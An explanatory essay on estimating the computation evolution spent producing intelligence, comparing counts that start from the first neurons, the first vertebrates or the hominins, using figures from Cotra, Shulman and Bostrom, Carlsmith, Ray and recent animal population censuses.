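# Which span of evolutionary history counts as the search for intelligence

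## How evolution's search is turned into a number

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, by trying out vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to measure that effort by estimating how many arithmetic steps a computer would need to do what all the nervous systems along the way did. Their answers depend heavily on where the count begins. Published figures for populations and brain activity give about 10^41 steps if the count runs from the first animals with neurons to humans. If it starts with the hominins, the members of the human line since its split from the chimpanzee line, the same kind of calculation gives roughly 10^34 steps, one ten-millionth as many.

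An estimate of evolution's search includes only what happened after its starting point. An estimate that starts at the hominins takes an ape's brain as given and counts only the later additions. Starting at the first neurons also counts the evolution that led from them to the ape's brain.

### Why anyone prices the search

A search here means a procedure that produces candidates, tests them and keeps the ones that do well. Natural selection is a search in this sense. Mutation and the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction produce the variants. The test is whether an animal survives and how many offspring it leaves. Animals with more offspring pass on more copies of their genes, and the next round of variants starts from those. In 2022, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, described evolution as a very large search through possible nervous systems and environments that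 eventually found the human brain.

Evolution was not aiming at intelligence, so calling it a search for intelligence could mislead. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the extra energy a better brain needs, or the slower growth to maturity, often outweighs its benefit to an animal. Much selection also went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. The totals therefore measure the computation that took place while intelligence happened to appear, and a deliberate search for it might need far less.

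People care about the total because of the argument that if evolution produced intelligence without foresight, intelligence can't be very hard to find, and engineers, who have foresight, should be able to find it too. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) wrote that the information-handling capacity of computers was growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems had grown during human evolution. He had been making the case since 1976, when he drew a comparison with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

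Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long, which for Chalmers means within centuries. It follows that AI will come unless disaster, disinclination or deliberate prevention gets in the way. The paper also lists the ways to resist the argument, which are to hold that evolution had supernatural help, relied on processes no machine can copy, ran through a history too complex to reproduce, or needed an enormous amount of luck. Adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises makes it clearer what an opponent has to deny, and Chalmers thinks the argument then makes at least a prima facie case.

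Luck is the hardest factor to account for when estimating how much computation evolution's search required. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possibility in which only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 ever produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had produced intelligence there, just as the inhabitants of a planet where it evolves easily would. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved contain anyone to ask how hard it was. If Earth was that lucky, the computation on Earth is almost no guide to how much a reliable search would need, since that total would have to include all the planets where intelligence never evolved.

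The same two authors separate a loose use of the argument from a literal one. In the loose use, evolution's success is general evidence that the problem is not extremely hard, whatever method engineers choose. In the literal use, engineers would rerun evolution on a computer by mutating programs and selecting among them. The size of the original search matters much more in the literal use, because it is the amount of computation engineers would need before any efficiency gains.

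### The formula

The estimates come down to one multiplication:

**total FLOP = seconds elapsed × individuals alive at one time × FLOP/s per brain**

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step by a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a measure of speed. The two are easy to confuse, and many authors write FLOPS for the speed. The second and third factors in the formula are averages over the whole span. When very different kinds of animals coexist, one multiplies the factors separately for each kind and adds the products.

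Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this method to reach the figure of 10^41 FLOP, known as the evolution anchor. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution.) The same work contains the smallest possible example, a single person growing up. Cotra allows a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity, and 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain:

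10^9 seconds × 1 individual × 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^24 FLOP

By the standards of the AI industry this is not much. Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, and nobody would have mistaken it for a capable adult. One reason that Cotra gives for distrusting the lifetime figure is that babies may arrive with a good deal already in place, such as a feel for faces, for the structure of language and for how objects behave. A lifetime count gets all of that for nothing. (Some summaries give 10^27 FLOP for a lifetime. That is Cotra's forecast for an AI system, after multiplying by about a thousand because engineers will probably be less efficient than a child's brain.)

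### How fast is a brain?

The 10^15 in the example comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate what speed would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task the human brain performs, given the right software.

Carlsmith's main method estimates the computation needed to model the signals that pass between neurons. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary written for Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith and Cotra then worked, gives the steps. A human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals arriving at synapses every second. A simple model of what one signal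 does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modeling whether each neuron fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range.

Other methods give a wider range of estimates. Moravec once put the retina at 10^9 calculations per second, which scales up to between 10^12 and 10^15 for a whole brain, but he wrongly assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells scale up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s, though they may use far more arithmetic than the task needs. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. That leaves room for an error of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The estimate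 is also of how much computation would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed.

Small nervous systems are no better understood. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. This matters because tiny animals are so numerous. Cotra assigns a nematode about 10^4 FLOP/s based on its roughly 7,500 synapses, which is a little over 1 FLOP/s per synapse. The human estimate works out at 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse, so the two rates are nearly the same. If both rates are wrong by the same factor of a hundred, both totals change by a factor of a hundred and the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio would change only if the error were different for worms and humans.

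### Where to start, and whom to count

| Starting point | Years ago | Seconds elapsed | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neurons | about 600 million | 1.9 × 10^16 | Genetic dating of the first animals; some estimates exceed 700 million |
| First vertebrates | about 520 million | 1.6 × 10^16 | Fossil fish from Chengjiang, China |
| First primates | about 66 million | 2.1 × 10^15 | Oldest fossils often classed as primates; genetic estimates run older |
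| Growth of the hominin brain | about 2.5 million | 8 × 10^13 | Early skulls of the genus *Homo*; the split from the chimpanzee line came about 7 million years ago |

Specialists dispute every row, but rarely by as much as a factor of two, which is negligible on this scale. Moving the start from the first neurons to the growth of the hominin brain cuts the elapsed time by a factor of about 240, or between two and three orders of magnitude. The totals differ by seven orders of magnitude, so the rest of the difference has to come from how many animals one counts and how much computation their brains did.

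An all-animal count includes every animal of the chosen kind that lived during the span, whether or not humans descend from it. A lineage count includes only the populations humans descend from. For example, an ant that lived alongside an early primate would be included in an all-animal count that covers insects, but not in a lineage count.

Choosing a starting point also means guessing where the improbable events were. A hard step is an evolutionary change expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never get past it. If the first nervous systems were a hard step, a count that begins with the primates leaves out the part of the history that would take the most search. That can still be reasonable if engineers don't have to repeat the step. Shulman and Bostrom make this point about the chemistry cells use to obtain energy, which may have taken up a large share of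 all the selection on Earth. Computers don't need that chemistry because they run on electricity.

### What FLOP leave out

A search can be measured by the number of individuals tested as well as by brain activity. The computer scientist Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth. A worm and a human each count as one trial under this measure, whereas in FLOP one human brain counts for more than 10^11 nematodes.

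Shulman and Bostrom prefer to count neurons, because testing the candidates is usually the most computationally demanding part of an evolutionary algorithm, and a test of intelligence plausibly has to simulate a brain as it develops and learns. But selection depends only on how many offspring an animal leaves, however much its brain computes in its lifetime, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that an adequate test might need far fewer operations than a whole life of neural activity.

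A third measure uses energy. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2024 draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, starts from the sunlight that reaches the Earth and converts it into computation at the efficiency of the human body or the human brain. This gives upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, just under Cotra's total of about 10^41. But the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and a 20-watt brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, so 600 million years of sunlight could power about 10^47 FLOP. Either the draft counts only a small fraction of this energy or it assumes a much less efficient conversion. In both cases, sunlight alone does not rule out 10^41 FLOP.

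The formula also leaves out the animals' environment. A neuron's behaviour depends on what reaches it from outside, so rerunning evolution would require computing the environment as well. Sempere (2022) raises this objection in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* and illustrates it with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose training had to keep track of the board as well as the network. Sempere does not know how much computation the formula omits. His low estimate is based on the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and his high one on a planet with a realistic atmosphere, which might exceed the capacity of any current supercomputer.

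The total computation depends heavily on whether the simulated animals share an environment. A single Minecraft world for all of them would add a negligible amount to the 10^25 FLOP/s that Cotra assigns to their nervous systems, but a separate copy for each of her 10^21 animals would take fifty million times as much computation as the nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the environment needs to be very realistic. They expect that an artificial one designed to reward abstract reasoning would produce intelligence more efficiently than a close copy of nature.

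## Counting from the first neurons

Two estimates cover the whole span from the first nervous systems to humans and count every animal alive during it. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom based theirs on insect neurons, and in 2020 Cotra based hers on nematode worms. The published results look further apart than they are because one is a speed of computation and the other a total, and because the earlier paper has an arithmetic error.

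### Shulman and Bostrom's insects

Shulman and Bostrom take from a 1952 paper the estimate that about 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To be on the high side, they give every insect the brain of a fruit fly:

10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons

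They then multiply by ten to allow for copepods (tiny crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Humans hardly affect the total. Before farming, fewer than 10^7 people were alive at once, each with under 10^11 neurons, which is less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

The calculation simulates all these neurons for a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. Insects evolved only about 400 million years ago, so the calculation includes them for about 600 million years before they existed. Shulman and Bostrom ask how fast a computer would have to be to simulate the whole history in one year. It would have to run a billion times faster than real time, so the required speed is 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 times the computing speed needed to simulate one neuron in real time. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so multiplying the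 required speed by that number gives the total amount of computation.

The cost of one neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simplified into larger units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
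| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through the cell's membrane | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments, each with its own currents | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. A very simple neuron takes 1,000 FLOP/s, and their least demanding models reduce that by two to three orders of magnitude, to between 1 and 10 FLOP/s. The required speed is then at least 10^34 FLOP/s. A speed of 10^31 would require neurons that take only 0.001 FLOP/s each, which would result from subtracting the three orders of magnitude twice.

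The slip affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even a century of continued hardware progress would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds 15 orders of magnitude, which would bring the K computer's successors to 10^31 FLOP/s. That would just about reach the lower end as printed, but it falls short of the corrected lower end by a factor of a thousand, so the conclusion holds only with the correction.

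The ten orders of magnitude between the top and bottom of the table come entirely from the choice of neuron model. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain works out to 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, which falls between the second and third rows. Human neurons have unusually many synapses, so an insect neuron should need less. The most detailed model implies 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain, about the most that Carlsmith thought a computer was likely to need, so the last row is better read as an upper limit than as a likely requirement.

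Shulman and Bostrom would reduce all these totals because natural selection is inefficient. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck on a design that is better than similar designs but worse than some very different ones. They don't know whether a more efficient search would reduce the totals by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

### Cotra's worms

Cotra multiplies three numbers:

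10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The time comes from an online database of dates estimated from genetic data, which puts the split between animals and other complex life about 600 million years ago. Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra assumes the first nervous systems are about that old. More precisely, 600 million years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which would double the total. Other starting dates hardly change the total. Quanta Magazine's *Ctenophores Aren’t Just Beautiful. They’re Biological Wonders* (2026) places the split between comb jellies and other animals around 700 million years ago, and *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence* dates the origin of sponges to between 615 and 579 million years ago.

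The number of animals is much less certain. Estimates of the nematodes alive today run from 10^20 to 10^22, and Cotra takes the middle. She chose nematodes after comparing them with humans, at the other end of the range of brain sizes. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second, and 10^21 nematodes at 10^4 each perform 10^25, so the very small brains and the very large ones contribute about equally today. But the human population has been this large only recently. With the 10^7 people that Shulman and Bostrom allow for the time before farming, the human total drops to 10^22 FLOP every second, a thousandth of the nematodes'. Cotra thinks the number of tiny animals probably stayed about the same throughout the 600 million years, so she treats the nematode as typical of the whole period, though this is a guess based on one estimate of today's population.

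She calls this typical animal the "average ancestor," which is misleading because humans don't descend from nematodes, whose line separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. The figure includes the 10^21 worms simply because they were alive, so it is an all-animal count. A lineage count over the same period would include far fewer animals.

The count also leaves out insects, so it isn't a complete all-animal count. Cotra's estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm with 302 neurons works out to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Applying that rate to Shulman and Bostrom's 10^24 insect neurons gives 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s, three times the total for all nematodes. If the typical insect has only 3,000 neurons, the insect total is a tenth of the nematode total. Leaving out insects therefore understates the total by at most a factor of four, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the worms.

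Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, 3 × 10^41, but this is partly luck. Their world has 10^25 neurons, about thirty times as many as Cotra's nematodes have, and runs for about three times as long. With Cotra's figure for compute per neuron, it would need 10^43 FLOP. The totals are close because the 2012 paper's lowest estimate is only 1 FLOP/s per neuron.

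Ahuja and Schmidt find numbers this large hard to take seriously. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By Cotra's estimate, the world's nematodes perform that much computation in two seconds. Since two seconds of nematode activity has never produced anything like GPT-4, the comparison is a good reason to doubt that a FLOP inside a worm contributes as much to the search for intelligence as a FLOP of training, though it doesn't show that Cotra's nematode estimate is wrong.

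Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this figure than on any of her others and that more research could easily improve it. Her forecast of what AI would need, which she based on this figure, has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and leans toward smaller amounts. She believed that engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, such as using smaller populations or a less noisy test of which animals do best, and this was a reason to move the middle of the forecast below 10^41. She kept it at 10^41, partly to make up for things her count omits. Two of those omissions concern the choice of starting point.

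### Why not start earlier?

Shulman and Bostrom extend their point about the chemistry of cells to everything before nervous systems. If the ideas that matter for AI lie in how nervous systems are built, engineers can skip the rest. Shulman and Bostrom credit the argument to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who used it in 2008 to argue that people could retrace evolution's progress in much less time.

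Counting from the first neurons leaves out a huge amount of computation. Between 4 × 10^30 and 6 × 10^30 bacteria and other cells without a nucleus are alive today, hundreds of billions of times the number of insects. Suppose that simulating each of them took just 1 FLOP/s. Over the roughly 3.5 billion years that such cells have existed, the total would be about 5 × 10^47 FLOP, more than a million times Cotra's figure, without counting any animals.

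Cotra's starting point is a randomly connected nerve net of a few dozen cells. *Revisiting nerve nets*, a 2026 review, describes a nerve net as a regular mesh of nerve fibers that doesn't gather into cords and whose cell bodies don't cluster into ganglia, the knots of nerve cells that many animals have in place of a brain. Jellyfish, comb jellies and some worms have nerve nets, and the review stresses how much these vary in wiring and function. A random net is cruder than these, so Cotra's count includes arranging the first nerve cells into something useful but not making the cells themselves.

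Eric Baum has argued that evolution produced something valuable for AI before the first neurons. Shulman and Bostrom summarize his point in a footnote, saying that the way the genome is organized is itself a good representation for an evolutionary search. A representation here is the code used to describe the candidates in a search, and it determines what a small random change will do. Changing characters at random in a computer program nearly always breaks it, but a mutation in an animal's DNA can lengthen a limb or add a body segment and leave an animal that still works. If billions of years of selection among simpler organisms produced a code with that property, an estimate that starts at the first neurons leaves out the selection that produced it. Engineers already have artificial neurons, but they may not have an equally good code for describing whole brains.

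Cotra omits two things, the precursors of neurons (the cell signaling systems from which nerve cells developed) and the computation needed to simulate DNA. She notes that for an ancestor with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. An adult *C. elegans* worm has about a thousand body cells, so simulating its DNA would take as much computation as simulating its nervous system if each cell needed only 10 FLOP/s. At a million FLOP/s per cell, the worms alone would bring the total to 10^46 FLOP. But nobody has shown that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate DNA inside living cells. A program that stores a genome as a string of letters, copies it with occasional errors and builds a nervous system from it might work as well.

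Starting at the first neurons therefore means assuming that evolution needed little or no search to find nerve cells and the genetic code for building animals. It doesn't require assuming which later steps took a lot of search, because the count includes the first brain, the vertebrate brain and human language, whichever of them was the improbable event.

### Counting more than brains

In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), the blogger Meandering Moose argues that counting neurons is a mistake wherever one begins. When a child learns, the brain itself changes, and on average each bit of neural activity moves it toward greater intelligence. Evolution instead improves DNA, and a lifetime of thinking changes the DNA only through the number of offspring. The heart, the gut and the weather also affect that number, so the blogger sees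 no special reason to count neurons.

The blogger's alternative is to simulate everything down to the atom, at one calculation per atom per second. The inputs are 10^28 atoms in a person, 10^10 people and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment:

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 = 10^44 atoms

10^44 atoms × 1 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The post gives 10^40 atoms and a total of 10^70, neither of which follows from its inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt corrected the total to 10^60. They also call the factor of 10^6 arbitrary and point out that one calculation per atom is far too few, since every atom's motion depends on the atoms around it. The objection about DNA correctly describes what selection acts on, but it sets no limit on what the simulation should include, since the same reasoning would require including the Sun. An engineer needs to know which parts of the world are necessary for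 intelligence to evolve, and few people would say that every atom is.

Sempere's complaint that Cotra leaves out the environment is a milder form of the same objection. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that running a supercomputer built to model the atmosphere for a billion years, alongside the simulation of all the animals, would add only 4 × 10^29 FLOP, though this would provide very little environmental detail for 10^21 animals.

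In the discussion of Sempere's post, one commenter asked how detailed the simulated environment could be without raising Cotra's total much. Adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment would raise the total by 40%, well within its margin of error. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 10^12 FLOP/s for every square of ten meters by ten meters, as much as a high-end graphics card provides. Sempere was only partly persuaded, because animals and objects would keep crossing between squares and the world would have to stay consistent. Another commenter quoted Cotra's view that programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games do, and that the computation needed for environments probably won't have to grow faster than that needed for the programs inside them.

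Nobody yet knows how detailed the simulated world must be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the coarsest world that could produce intelligence before giving up. They came to think the attempt was self-defeating, because someone who shrinks the planet and thins out its animals until the simulation is feasible is no longer measuring what evolution did. Jennifer Lin, whose review of Cotra's report they summarize, adds that simulated brains would also need bodies, or at least senses and some means of acting. She also says the search would have to cover as many kinds of brain as evolution did, but she gives no figure for either requirement.

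Energy offers a way to limit the total without deciding which animals or surroundings to include. The researcher Ege Erdil takes this route in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. It begins with the Landauer limit, the least energy that a physical device can use to erase one bit of information. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year and radiates them back into space. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit costs 3 × 10^-23 joules, so a year's energy would pay for about 10^47 erasures. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil then makes four deductions:

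- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin
- two to three because a single FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four to five because real devices use far more than the minimum energy
- two to three because most of the Earth's energy does not go into evolution

That leaves between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil chooses 10^36, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years, and considers that large enough to be safe.

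The first three deductions leave between 3 × 10^12 and 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. A human brain performs about 5 × 10^13, so Erdil has in effect assumed that life computes about as efficiently as a brain. The last deduction, for energy that goes to other uses, is probably too small. Plants and algae store only about a thousandth of the sunlight, and nervous systems run on a small part of what is stored. If nervous systems received a hundredth of that stored energy, the limit would be about 2 × 10^42 FLOP, still above Cotra's total.

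Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP are much lower than Erdil's. Their best guesses are lower still, at about 2 × 10^37 using the efficiency of the whole human body and 9 × 10^37 using that of the brain. Spread over a billion years, even the larger guess gives all the animals on Earth only 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the equivalent of three million human brains. That seems far too little for a planet full of insects, fish and worms, so these guesses are a poor reason to lower Cotra's estimate. Their method is also subject to the uncertainty about brains. If they had put the human brain at 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, all of these figures would be a hundred times higher.

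### Did neurons evolve once or twice?

If nerve cells evolved more than once, starting the search with them already in place is less of a head start. The case for a second origin rests on comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of fused hairs.

Neurons are found in comb jellies, cnidarians (the group that includes jellyfish and corals) and bilaterians (the much larger group that includes worms, insects and humans). Sponges have none, and neither do placozoans, tiny flat animals that creep over surfaces in the sea. According to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025), the neurons of cnidarians and bilaterians almost certainly have a common origin. It is unclear whether the neurons of comb jellies share that origin.

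Much of the argument concerns which animals branched off first. Throughout the twentieth century, biologists assumed that sponges did. In 2008, Dunn and colleagues compared 150 genes across 77 species and found that comb jellies had split off before sponges. Later studies have gone back and forth, and *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life* (2026) describes the dispute as no closer to an end. The answer seems to depend on the method. According to *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies* (2025), analyses that use complex models of how genes change tend to put sponges first, while those that focus on collecting large amounts of data tend to favor comb jellies.

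In 2023, evidence from chromosomes also seemed to favor the comb jellies. Sponges, cnidarians and bilaterians appear to share certain chromosome fusions that comb jellies lack. Such fusions are hard to undo, so the simplest explanation is that they happened after the comb jellies branched off. The 2025 paper questions the statistical test behind that result.

Knowing which branch of the animal tree split off first would not tell us whether neurons evolved once or twice. *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* (2026) gives two possibilities if comb jellies split off first. Either their neurons and muscles evolved separately from those of other animals, or the ancestor of all animals had such cells and sponges and placozoans later lost them or changed them beyond recognition. Two origins is then the simpler history, because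 a single origin requires two losses. If sponges split off first, a single origin still requires a loss in the placozoans, which most biologists place closer to cnidarians and bilaterians than to comb jellies, so the two histories are about equally simple. Simplicity is weak evidence here, because losing a kind of cell may be far easier than evolving one.

*Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* (2026), a wiring map of the comb jelly's balance organ, reviews several ways the animal's neurons look unusual. Some of them fuse into a continuous net, whereas neurons in most animals stay separate and pass signals across synapses. Comb jellies also have a large set of neuropeptides, small signaling molecules, that no other animals share. Early searches did not find the genes that usually mark a nerve cell, and researchers identified the different types of neuron only by looking for the precursors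 of those neuropeptides. These findings fit either a separate origin or a common origin followed by some 700 million years of separate evolution.

Recent papers still make different assumptions about the origin of neurons. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* (2026), a study of the small freshwater cnidarian *Hydra*, puts the first neurons in the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians, more than 650 million years ago, which implies that comb jellies evolved theirs independently. *Non-visual photoreceptive brain specification in sea urchin larvae* (2025) leaves open whether they did.

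If neurons evolved twice, that would be good evidence that an early animal could develop them without extraordinary luck, but it would tell us little about how likely the earlier steps were. The common ancestor of comb jellies and humans already had a genome that could build a body out of many cells, and that genome evolved only once, so Baum's case for an earlier start would be as strong as before. If neurons evolved only once, the evidence would be harder to interpret, because their evolution may have been improbable, or it may have been easy but had no reason to happen again.

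## Counting from the first vertebrates

The oldest fossil vertebrates are about 80 million years younger than the first neurons, so starting the count with vertebrates shortens the span by only about an eighth. It changes the list of animals much more, because it excludes worms and insects, which account for nearly all of the total in the estimates of Cotra and of Shulman and Bostrom. The remaining animals are mostly fish, so the total depends on how much computation one assigns to a fish.

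### Ray's count

In *How many neurons are there?*, Ray (2017) estimated how many neurons are alive today and how many neuron-years there have been, where a neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commissioned the count, and Ray last updated it in March 2018. Counting neuron-years has the advantage of not requiring the animals' lifespans, which for nematodes range from three days to fifteen years.

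For each group of animals, Ray looked for an estimate of the population, chose a species with a known number of neurons to stand for the group, and multiplied. Three groups account for nearly everything:

| Group | Animals alive today | Neurons per animal | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 4 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 | 302 | 1.2 × 10^23 to 7.7 × 10^23 |
| Land arthropods | 10^19 | 5,800 for most, 100,000 to 200,000 for the largest 1 to 5% | 6 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 |
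| Ocean fish | up to 2.8 × 10^16 | 5 million for a very small fish | 4.2 × 10^22 to 1.45 × 10^23 |
| Everything else | | | probably under 10^22 |

The low nematode figure comes from soil samples at 12 sites and a survey of the sea floor. The high one works out to five million worms on every square meter of the planet, which is consistent with an older source's "several million". The body of the report goes up to 2.7 × 10^24 neurons, which would take 9 × 10^21 worms. That is exactly a hundred times Ray's own figure for the sea floor, so it looks like an error in the exponent. Most of the land arthropods are mites and springtails. Springtails are tiny wingless relatives of insects, and nobody had counted their neurons, so the 5,800 is a fruit fly's neuron count scaled down by body size.

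The fish estimate took more guesswork. Ray started from an acoustic survey that estimated the ocean's fish at 10^10 tonnes, most of them in the mesopelagic zone, the dim water between 200 and 1,000 meters down. The species that people catch make up about a tenth of that weight. For the upper figure, she assumed that all the rest are bristlemouths, fish of about a third of a gram with as many neurons as a zebrafish. For the lower figure, she assumed that the rest have the same mix of sizes as the catch. This yields fewer neurons because bigger fish have less brain per gram of body.

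The total is between 10^23 and 10^24 neurons. The 7.3 billion people alive in 2015 had 6 × 10^20, less than 1% of that total.

To get from today's neurons to neuron-years, *How many neurons are there?* uses two methods. The low figure multiplies the low count for today, 2.29 × 10^23, by the 470 million years since insects appeared, which gives 1.1 × 10^32 neuron-years. The high figure, 6.8 × 10^32, assumes that the number of neurons has risen and fallen with the total mass of plants and animals over the past 540 million years. Nobody has data on how many fish there were in the distant past, so Ray started the fish 360 million years ago, when sharks and other predators diversified, on the reasoning that many kinds of predator need plenty of prey:

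4.2 × 10^22 to 1.45 × 10^23 neurons × 3.6 × 10^8 years = 1.5 × 10^31 to 5.2 × 10^31 neuron-years

Including land vertebrates raises the upper end only to 5.25 × 10^31 neuron-years. The some 107 billion people who have ever lived, at 30 years each, account for only about 3 × 10^23 neuron-years, roughly a hundred-millionth of the vertebrate total.

Starting the count at the first vertebrates cuts the neuron-years by a factor of 7 if the low figures are used for both ranges, and by a factor of 13 if the high figures are used. Dividing the extremes of one range by the opposite extremes of the other gives vertebrates between a half and a fiftieth of all neuron-years, but this combines high assumptions about fish with low ones about everything else, or the reverse. Counting fish at their present abundance from 520 million years ago would add at most 44%, and probably much less, since Ray expects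 that the earliest fish had very small brains and took a long time to become common.

Hardly any of these fish were our ancestors, because our line came ashore about 375 million years ago, before Ray's fish count begins. Land vertebrates other than people and livestock have at most about 3 × 10^21 neurons today, a few percent of what the fish have. The vertebrate figure is therefore an all-animal count like Cotra's, except that fish make up most of it instead of worms.

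### Newer censuses

Biologists have since counted all three groups more carefully, and Ray's estimates for worms and arthropods hold up well. *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2019) estimates from 6,759 soil samples that the world's surface soils hold 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes. Ray's figure for soil is 3 × 10^20, but half of it is an allowance for worms deeper than 10 centimeters. The new samples reach only 15 centimeters (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2020, *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition*). Doubling the new figure to allow for deeper worms, as Ray did, and adding the sea floor gives close to 10^21 worms, which is within Ray's range and almost exactly the number Cotra used.

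The match is even closer for arthropods. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, combined measurements from about 500 sites and estimated that the soil contains 10^19 arthropods, give or take a factor of two. More than 95% of them are mites and springtails. This counts against Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10^24 insect neurons, since nearly all of these animals are much smaller than a fruit fly. Ray's total for these animals is 5 to 17 times lower.

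The 10^10 tonnes of fish that Ray relied on is now one of the higher estimates. According to *Multiple Approaches to the Trophic Role of Mesopelagic Fish*, later work lowered the estimate for mesopelagic fish to between 3.8 and 8.3 billion tonnes, and then to 2.4 billion. SUMMER's *Final report* (2025), from a European project on the mesopelagic zone, estimates 1.3 billion tonnes and gives the published range as 1 to 20 billion. Fish are hard to count because they avoid nets and are difficult to distinguish on an echosounder from siphonophores, jellyfish relatives whose gas bladders reflect sound strongly. *Sonophore enables autonomous observation of micronekton communities in the ocean twilight zone* (Downie, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) still reports acoustic estimates from 1.8 to 16 billion tonnes for small fish, squid and crustaceans together.

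If SUMMER's number is right, vertebrates have had only 2 × 10^30 to 7 × 10^30 neuron-years, and starting the count with them cuts the all-animal figure by a factor of 50 to 90 instead of 7 to 13.

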